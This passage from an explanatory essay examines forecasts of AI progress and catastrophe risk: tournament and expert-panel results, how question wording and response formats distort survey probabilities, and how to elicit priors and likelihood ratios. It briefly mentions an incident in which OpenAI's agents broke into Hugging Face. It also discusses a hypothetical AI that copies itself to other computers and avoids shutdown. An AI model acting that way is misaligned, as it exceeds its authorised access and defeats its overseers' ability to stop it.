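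More recent forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

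Todd also scored his own August 2025 forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but AI reached 94% by September. He blames two technical mistakes. He assumed that progress would fall back halfway to its older, slower trend, and he failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters with no feelings about AI could have made the same mistakes.

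Company leaders had commercial reasons to sound confident, yet their forecasts held up well, so a forecaster's motive is poor evidence that the forecast is wrong. But Todd scored forecasts of what AI could do and how much money it would make, not of the harm it would cause. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now were right.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

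A tournament gives one set of estimates, which soon become dated. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including people from universities and the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks, and the tenth, from 16 June to 7 July, dealt with benefits.

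Panellists in both waves forecast some outcomes twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median forecasts. Those for benefits come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

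| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US losses from cybercrime in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

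As in the tournament, "catastrophe" here means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 when given no assumption about the speed of progress.

These conditional forecasts help show how underestimating AI progress affects estimates of risk. Suppose a forecaster accepts the median figures for 2050, a 1% chance of catastrophe if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. She gives rapid progress a 20% chance and treats slow progress as the only alternative. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. If surprising results then raise her probability of rapid progress to 60%, the total rises to 3.4%. It can't exceed 5% while she accepts these conditional figures. Ruth's 3% is within that range, but Owen's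 43% can't come only from expecting faster progress than the panel does. He must also think rapid progress would be far more dangerous than the panel thinks.

The tournament's experts gave a catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance, while the LEAP experts later gave it 2%, even though AI had progressed faster than expected in the years between. A likely reason is that the two projects recruited different kinds of experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The earlier experts were not necessarily wrong, but the median expert forecast depends on which experts an organiser can recruit.

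The estimate also depends on how broadly the organiser defines harm. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts considered 24 risks and, on average, gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85%. They overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but still far above LEAP's 0.3% for 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. MIT counted a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or "intangible" harms such as the collapse of privacy as catastrophic. A person who dislikes what AI has already done to privacy can think its collapse is likely without expecting anybody to die.

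### Why the public forecasts less harm but rates AI as riskier

In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Yet in the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, the public rated AI developments as riskier than researchers did.

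The public is also pessimistic outside Germany. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth LEAP wave, in which panellists judged the overall effect of AI on the United States over the next 20 years.

| Group | Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 (median) | Share expecting a positive effect over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% | 69.8% |
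| Experts | 62% | 57.5% |
| Public | 35% | 42.0% |

The superforecasters were the most confident that AI would cause a major accident or attack, and the most likely to expect a good overall effect. These answers are consistent because the threshold for such an event is low. A fault in hospital software that killed 60 people would meet it but barely affect the balance of good and harm over two decades. The panel thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes.

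The public may be thinking of familiar harms. A person who expects AI to take his job and make his children lonelier has good reason to rate it as risky for him, even if he expects no single disaster. Two-thirds of the public panel expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Experts agreed, but were more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on problem-solving and difficult decisions.

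Expectations about AI's power may matter too. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The public's average was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. If AI turns out no more important than credit cards, it will be less likely to crash a power grid or cure diseases.

Some members of the public may also have underestimated how risk accumulates. A 4% chance of a harm event each year gives about a 62% chance of at least one in 24 years (1 − 0.96²⁴), while a yearly chance of just under 2% gives about 35%. The two medians therefore correspond to yearly chances only about two percentage points apart, and someone who thought mainly about the next few years could easily give the lower one.

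The public viewed AI less favourably, yet gave the lower probability of a harm event. If dislike of AI dominated the public's answers, it should have raised this probability as well as the ratings of risk. Within the public, the people who dislike AI most might still give the highest probabilities, but the published medians would not show this.

### How forecasts changed between 2025 and 2026

The question about AI's impact by 2040 was the first that LEAP repeated. Panellists answered it in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Among those who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

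Superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts had, so they rightly revised their estimates more. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 without an organised debate, which had failed to bring them closer together in 2022.

Individual answers were much less consistent. About 15% of matched participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs, also by more than one level. Some may have had good reasons, such as seeing how slowly their own employer adopted AI. Others probably just gave a slightly different answer to a vague question, as people do when asked the same thing twice.

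Experts' forecasts of specific AI abilities also kept falling behind actual progress. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems. But something similar happened in spring 2026 with a measure of how long a software task AI can complete reliably. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a new result put one model at 3.1 hours before that survey had closed.

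A good Bayesian should not be able to predict the direction of her mistakes. If her forecasts have been too low three times in a row for the same reason, she should raise the next one until it is as likely to be too high as too low. By this standard, forecasters responded too weakly to news about AI.

Most groups underestimated AI's abilities. Feelings don't obviously explain this, because people who like AI and people who fear it might both be expected to exaggerate what it can do. The groups may have relied on experience instead. Forecasters have often done well by assuming that trends will continue slowly and that promoters of new technology exaggerate, and many people had seen AI disappoint. Relying on such experience is reasonable until conditions change, and then it leads to repeated errors in one direction.

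### Signs of affect in the forecasts

Neither the published tournament results nor the LEAP reports include a measure of how forecasters felt about AI. But if a general feeling shaped their probabilities, those probabilities should show certain patterns.

| Pattern that a general feeling would produce | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| People who forecast more harm from AI forecast less benefit | No direct test in LEAP; a partial one in a survey of researchers |
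| People who see more risk from AI also see more risk from other sources | Found in the 2022 tournament |
| Forecasts do not respond to relevant news | Mixed results |
| Forecasts become more extreme when no result will soon check them | Found among the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk |

The pattern most closely tied to the affect heuristic is a negative correlation between the harm and the benefit people expect. LEAP's medians don't show whether its experts fit this pattern, because they compare scenarios rather than people. The median forecasts are for both more catastrophes and longer lives under rapid progress, but the experts who expect the most harm could still be the ones who expect the least benefit.

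The institute could test this by checking whether panellists who gave a high probability of catastrophe also forecast more deaths from malaria. It probably already has the data, because the ninth and tenth waves drew on the same panel. It would need to compare people's forecasts for a single scenario, such as rapid progress, because people who expect AI to be powerful would otherwise tend to forecast both more harm and more benefit, which could hide the influence of a feeling.

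Some negative correlation would be reasonable even then, because a catastrophe might destroy clinics and laboratories. But this should have little effect on the median forecasts of people who give catastrophe a 10% chance, since their median still describes a world without one. If their median forecast for malaria deaths were still much higher than other people's, a general feeling about AI could plausibly explain the difference. So could a belief that AI will not work very well in medicine, which the panel's written reasons might reveal.

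The best available evidence on individuals comes from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Of the researchers who considered bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes, even though answers had to total 100%. If a strong feeling about AI had shaped all their answers, they would have given extremely good outcomes a lower chance. But 5% is a low threshold, and feelings could easily have had a weaker influence on these answers.

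The tournament did find a general factor, in that participants who gave higher probabilities for disasters caused by AI also tended to give higher ones for those caused by biological threats and nuclear weapons. Karger suggests that participants differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect regulators to respond. Both are beliefs that people can support with historical evidence. But a gloomy temperament would produce the same correlations, and so would a habit of using larger numbers for anything unlikely. The format of a question can also enormously change the probabilities people give for unlikely events.

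Whatever this factor is, it seems to explain much of the disagreement about extinction. The nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, which is close to the eightfold difference on AI. If feelings about AI in particular had separated the groups, the gap should have been much wider for AI. It seems more likely that people who study a danger professionally give it higher probabilities than superforecasters do, whether because they know more about it or because worried people choose to study it.

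General pessimism is only a partial explanation, though. In LEAP's ninth wave, the institute divided each person's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause, which removes much of the effect of a person's tendency to give high or low numbers. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. These shares reflect beliefs about AI in particular, although a specific fear of AI could still raise them.

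There is little evidence on how risk estimates respond to news. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the organisers contacted a few tournament participants again, and most had kept their views. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023. The tournament's participants may have had less reason to change their estimates, because most of them already expected AGI by 2100. Learning that AGI might come sooner would matter less to a forecaster who thought it would probably be harmless whenever it came.

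The ninth wave allows a better test. It ended on 10 June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the institute has probabilities of catastrophe from before the incident. It could now ask the same panellists for new probabilities and for the likelihood ratio they would assign to the incident. If someone answers three, their odds should have tripled, unless other news also changed them. If their odds rose tenfold or stayed the same, they would need to explain the discrepancy.

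## How question wording and response scales change the answers

The probability a person reports can change when a researcher asks the question differently. Few people have worked out a probability that AI will cause human extinction, so most survey respondents have to produce one on the spot. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but not impossible might write 1% because it is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100%. If she also dislikes AI, she might write 5% instead. Before we treat either number as her belief, we need to know whether she would have given a similar one on a different scale.

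Experts take cues from the scale too. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), specialists in cancer of the oesophagus marked probabilities on a horizontal line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt the line gave them very little to go by, and when they marked several probabilities on the same line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. These specialists at least knew about real patients, whereas nobody estimating the risk of human extinction has past cases to go on.

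### The same question in percentages and as "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. According to Williams, they came largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. They answered in percentages, and their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

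| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |

The medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million differ by a factor of 600,000, compared with about 25 for Ruth and Owen's odds. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million deaths on average, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means fewer than 300. The list of examples contained no evidence about AI, so at least one of these medians, and perhaps both, is a poor record of what people believed.

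The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes barely changed, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. People may therefore have a more stable view of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large each danger is.

### Two explanations and a way to separate them

Anchoring is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has recently seen or has in mind. Most percentages people see in daily life lie between 1% and 99%, so they may treat 1% or 2% as the smallest sensible answer. In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked Khan for her probability that AI will cause extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

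The rare examples in the follow-up could also have been anchors. Someone who has just read about lightning and future presidents may look for a similarly small number. The institute later removed the rarest examples, and several people then chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just want to say that the risk is very low.

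The published comparison can't show how much each anchor contributed, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The institute also asked the same people twice, always in the same order. Some may have taken the second survey, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answers had been too high.

A better experiment would randomly assign new participants to one of four versions. The common examples could include rolling a five on a die (1 in 6) and dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100 over a lifetime).

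| Version | Expected median if only the format matters | Expected median if only the examples matter |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, common examples | About 2% | About 2% |
| Percentages, rare examples | About 2% | Far lower |
| "1 in X", common examples | Far lower | About 2% |
| "1 in X", rare examples | Far lower | Far lower |

If both matter, the two middle versions should give medians between those of the other two. Asking participants how they feel about AI would also show whether feelings predict the answers in every version. If people who dislike AI gave higher probabilities only when answering in percentages, the percentage format would be allowing their feelings to affect their answers.

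This experiment would explain the difference between the formats but wouldn't show which is more accurate. Researchers can test that on risks with known rates. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that sting allergies probably kill more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because she could compare the two causes of death. Extinction is much harder to compare with a lightning strike, so a format that works well for stings might not work for AI.

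### Whether the effect applies to experts

In 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Superforecasters are probably less affected, since they were willing to give forecasts far below 1% in the tournament. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million.

The effect is less clear for AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to researchers to some extent, although their training might reduce it. They also note that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, and take this as a sign that further examples of risks would not make researchers' answers radically lower. This is weak evidence, because people who read about AI risk mostly see others' estimates in percentages, such as 10%, and may have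 adopted one. The survey's organisers could test for the effect by giving a random half of the participants the "1 in X" version next time.

Wording also affects researchers' forecasts of AI progress, a subject they know much more about. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

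Other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap of almost 70 years. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs, and to name a job they expected machines to take over late.

A smaller change, to the format of the answer, also had a large effect. Some participants gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about tasks, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The mention of 50 years may have led people to think that such a wait was plausible. Liking or disliking AI does not obviously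 explain either effect, so wording can change answers a lot without involving feelings.

### A narrower event with a higher probability

The researchers in the 2023 survey also each answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Stated cause | Participants | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
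| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

If humanity dies out because it can't control advanced AI, then advances in AI have caused its extinction. The event in the second row is therefore one way the event in the first row could happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, as it was in the 2022 survey.

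The medians exaggerate the difference because many people answer with round numbers. But the means also differ, by 3.2 percentage points (about 2.7 standard errors), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Mentioning loss of control may have made extinction easier to imagine. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. YouGov suspected the same fallacy in an April 2023 poll, in which 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction but 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Some researchers may instead have misread the question about control. If they took it to mean "If humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", a higher answer would be reasonable.

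Adding a limit of 100 years made little difference. Researchers may think nearly all of the danger falls within this century, or they may have paid little attention to the date. AI Impacts argues that if the probability is 5% within 100 years, it must be at least 5% over all time. That is true for one person with consistent beliefs, but the result for loss of control shows that answers from different groups don't always fit this pattern.

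People who reuse a survey question can easily change it in ways that affect the answers. Kestin and Soares added the assumption that AI companies would be largely unimpeded to the first version of their question, and offered ranges instead of a blank space. They think these changes are part of the reason their Harvard audience gave higher answers than the researchers.

### The objection that the questions presuppose danger

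Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, told Scientific American that some questions asked people to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption, and he thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do.

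Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts adds that it tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and that it asked half of the participants about everyday harms such as misinformation before mentioning extinction.

Dietterich's objection applies to one of the survey's questions about extreme outcomes, in which participants had to assume that such machines would exist and then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9% on this question, compared with 14% to 19% on the three questions in the table, which did not include the assumption. If the assumption had inflated the estimates, we would expect the mean to be higher with it.

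This is odd, because nearly every participant answered both kinds of question, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. The response format may be the reason. Unlike writing a single number, dividing 100% among several outcomes reminds people of the alternatives to extinction.

Van Erven is right that the questions are vague, but specifying how extinction would happen might not lower people's estimates. The most specific version, which mentioned loss of control, had the highest median.

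In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, a critic quotes Grace as saying that noisy answers can still be good evidence if you average them. Averaging helps when some people answer too high and others too low, but not if a percentage scale pushes everyone's answer upwards, since the average then goes up too.

### Predicting a vote instead of an event

In November 2025, critics found that the first report from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, had misdescribed the experts' answers to a question about AI progress. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of what had happened. The report presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030.

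Suppose Ruth gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is higher than her probability. Working backwards, an answer of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
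|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

The institute asked about the vote because it can check those forecasts by counting votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It accepted the criticism and corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

The correction makes the report accurate, but it can't show which question the panellists thought they were answering. The scenarios and instructions filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had mistakenly given his probability of the scenario. If some panellists gave a probability and others gave a share of the vote, the average doesn't measure either one.

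The critics also objected that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. A member of the LEAP team replied that the phrase "best matching" allowed for this, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

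One remedy is to ask panellists for their own probability of each scenario, and then ask them to predict which one the panel will choose most often. The organisers could check the prediction in 2030, and readers would no longer have to guess the panellists' own probabilities. The dispute does not affect LEAP's conditional forecasts of catastrophe, because panellists making those forecasts assume a scenario rather than predict a vote about it.

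### Open questions, lists and question order

People are less likely to mention AI as a cause of extinction if they have to think of it themselves. In summer 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. It compared the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

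| Cause | Named without a list | Chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone who answered the open question named three causes, while people who saw the list chose about two on average. That should have made each cause more common without a list, yet the figure for AI was lower. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that writing it down would look silly. The two surveys were also about a year apart and used different samples, so some of the gap may not be due to the list.

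Public estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can differ severalfold between surveys, even when everyone answers in percentages. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the median was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. College graduates in a Forecasting Research Institute survey gave 2%.

Earlier questions may influence answers to later ones. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about AI ending humanity, after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought the earlier question might have frightened people. YouGov then polled another 1,000 people, first asking about extinction in general and then listing AI alongside eight other possible causes. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

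This is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once. Removing the frightening question may have lowered concern while the new questions about extinction raised it. To isolate the effect of order, a pollster has to ask the same questions in a random order within one poll.

YouGov randomised the wording of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included their critics' reply. Each version went to about 330 people, too few to reliably detect an effect of five points. But the frightening words are unlikely to have produced most of the support, since it was nearly as high without them.

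Concern and perceived likelihood also differed in the second poll. While 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. Some who expect such an end may welcome it, or see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent.

### Designing a question about AI risk

A question about AI risk should define the event, the date and what counts as AI causing it. "More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by the end of 2050" specifies the deaths and the date but not the cause. Two respondents could still disagree about whether to count a pandemic that terrorists started with a virus they designed with AI's help.

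Researchers should ask for each probability in two formats. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving statistics in several formats, and warns that some people think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. Using a fixed denominator avoids this mistake. People could answer once as a percentage and once as a number of chances in 10 million, with a random half giving the percentage first.

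A logarithmic scale is another option. *The Improbability Scale* converts a probability p into −log₁₀(p), so each extra point means an event is ten times less probable. A 2% chance scores 1.7 and a chance of 1 in 30 million scores 7.5. This leaves room for small probabilities, but the scale still influences the answers. If it runs from 0 to 10, someone with no idea may mark the midpoint, 5, which means a probability of 1 in 100,000.

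Surveys should also randomise the order of questions about different dangers, and of questions about benefits and harms. Otherwise, a frightening question about AI weapons might always come just before the one about extinction, and researchers couldn't tell how much it had raised the answers.

Finally, researchers can check whether each person's answers are consistent. The probability of extinction by 2050 can't be higher than the probability by 2100, and extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. If Owen breaks one of these rules, researchers can point it out and let him decide which answer to change. They can also restate his 2% as 200,000 chances in 10 million and ask whether he still means it.

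Researchers should keep both the original and the revised answers. Excluding everyone who gave inconsistent answers would remove many people who had no probability in mind, making the public's beliefs look firmer than they are. If the medians in the two formats still differ by a factor of thousands after people have seen the conversion, researchers should report neither as the public's estimate of the risk. The answers might still show whether people think AI is more dangerous than nuclear war.

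## Asking for prior beliefs and evidence separately

A probability that passes every consistency check can still mix what a person believed beforehand with how they read the evidence. Researchers can find out where feelings affect the judgement by separately recording the person's attitude to AI, their prior, and the likelihood ratio they give to a particular piece of evidence. They can then test whether people who like AI give different likelihood ratios from people who dislike it.

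Ruth and Owen both gave the Hugging Face hack a ratio of 3, so their feelings did not make them read that report differently. If people who like AI gave the hack an average ratio of 1.2, and people who dislike it gave 5, something connected with their attitudes would be affecting how they read evidence.

Researchers need to record people's attitudes and priors before showing them the evidence, because the evidence may change both. They also need a large sample. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes two studies, with 6,181 participants in total, of a similar question in politics: whether ideology predicts how well people update on evidence.

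### Calculating a likelihood ratio and catching an inconsistent answer

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger question. Suppose that before the hack, when Owen's probability of catastrophe was 20%, a researcher asks him about this crux: will independent testers find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself to other computers and avoid being switched off? Owen gives the finding a 20% chance. He puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 17.5% if it doesn't. His overall probability has to be the weighted average of the two:

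0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 17.5% = 6% + 14% = 20%

This matches the 20% he gave at the start. To get the likelihood ratio, the researcher divides the odds he would have after the finding by his odds now:

(30/70) ÷ (20/80) = 0.429 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.7

If 2030 passes without the finding, the same method gives a ratio of 0.85, so Owen would be slightly reassured.

The researcher can also get the ratio directly by asking how probable the finding is if the world is heading for catastrophe, and how probable it is if not. Owen's earlier answers imply 30% and 17.5%, a ratio of about 1.7. These percentages match his earlier figures only because he gives the finding and the catastrophe the same 20% chance. If he says 60% and 20% instead, his ratio is 3, and he has to decide which of his answers he believes.

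Some combinations of answers are impossible. Suppose Owen keeps his overall 20% for catastrophe, but gives the finding a 50% chance and catastrophe a 60% chance if the finding occurs. The probability of both would then be 30%, which is more than his overall probability of catastrophe. To keep the overall figure at 20%, his risk without the finding would have to be −20%.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an online survey that checked for this error and asked people to revise answers that failed the check. The rule it describes would miss the opposite error. For example, someone could give the finding a 90% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if the finding occurs and 20% overall. These answers would pass, although they imply an impossible 155% risk if the finding does not occur. Asking people to estimate that risk too, instead of calculating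 it for them, makes both errors visible.

### Why different likelihood ratios need not show bias

If people who dislike AI gave the finding a higher ratio, their background theories might explain it. One person may think such an AI brings the danger closer, while another may think that testers good enough to catch it will probably catch the next one too. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A person's likelihood ratio depends on their factual and causal premises, which may also have shaped their attitude to AI.

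People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system that defies a government, while someone who doesn't may picture a clumsy program that only technically meets the question's definition. They could give different answers and each be right about the event they have in mind.

Careless answers can create a false correlation too. Suppose Owen's true prior is 20%, but he writes 30%, and then gives 30% as his probability after the finding. His calculated ratio is 1, although his odds rose by a factor of 1.7. Errors that make the prior too high make the ratio too low, and vice versa. If people who dislike AI also give higher priors, these errors could make attitude and ratio look connected. This is a good reason to ask for the ratio directly.

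We can check anyone's answers for consistency, whatever theory they hold. If one result would move their probability, the other must move it in the opposite direction. Suppose Ruth, now at 3%, says she would stay at 3% if the testers reported the finding, because testers exaggerate, but would drop to 2% if they didn't. She is ignoring bad news about AI while still counting good news, so her answers can't all be right. If she gives the finding a 20% chance, the two answers average 2.2%, when they should average her current 3%.

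A single case like this may just reflect poor arithmetic. But if people who like AI tended to ignore the bad news, and people who dislike it tended to ignore the good news, different background theories could not justify the pattern. Thaler's political messages revealed motives for a similar reason, since a Bayesian would learn nothing from them.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI by 2100 a probability below 1% in its 2022 tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety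 researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of them.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated on a private forum and answered questions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

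| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours worked | 80 | 31 |
| Median probability at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

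### A factor of 208

A probability of 20% is odds of 1:4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1:832. The concerned group's odds were therefore about 208 times the sceptics', compared with a factor of 25 between Owen and Ruth.

As with Ruth and Owen, evidence that both groups read in the same way would leave this factor unchanged. Alarming evidence with a ratio of 10 would raise the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned group from 20% to 71%, widening the gap from about 20 percentage points to 70. Reassuring evidence with a ratio of one tenth would instead lower the two groups to 0.012% and 2.4%, narrowing the gap to about 2 points.

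A sceptic would need about ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the finding in Owen's example, to reach 20%. The same evidence would bring a concerned participant who interpreted it in the same way to 98%. One dramatic incident is therefore unlikely to settle the argument, unless the two sides interpret it very differently.

### The search for cruxes

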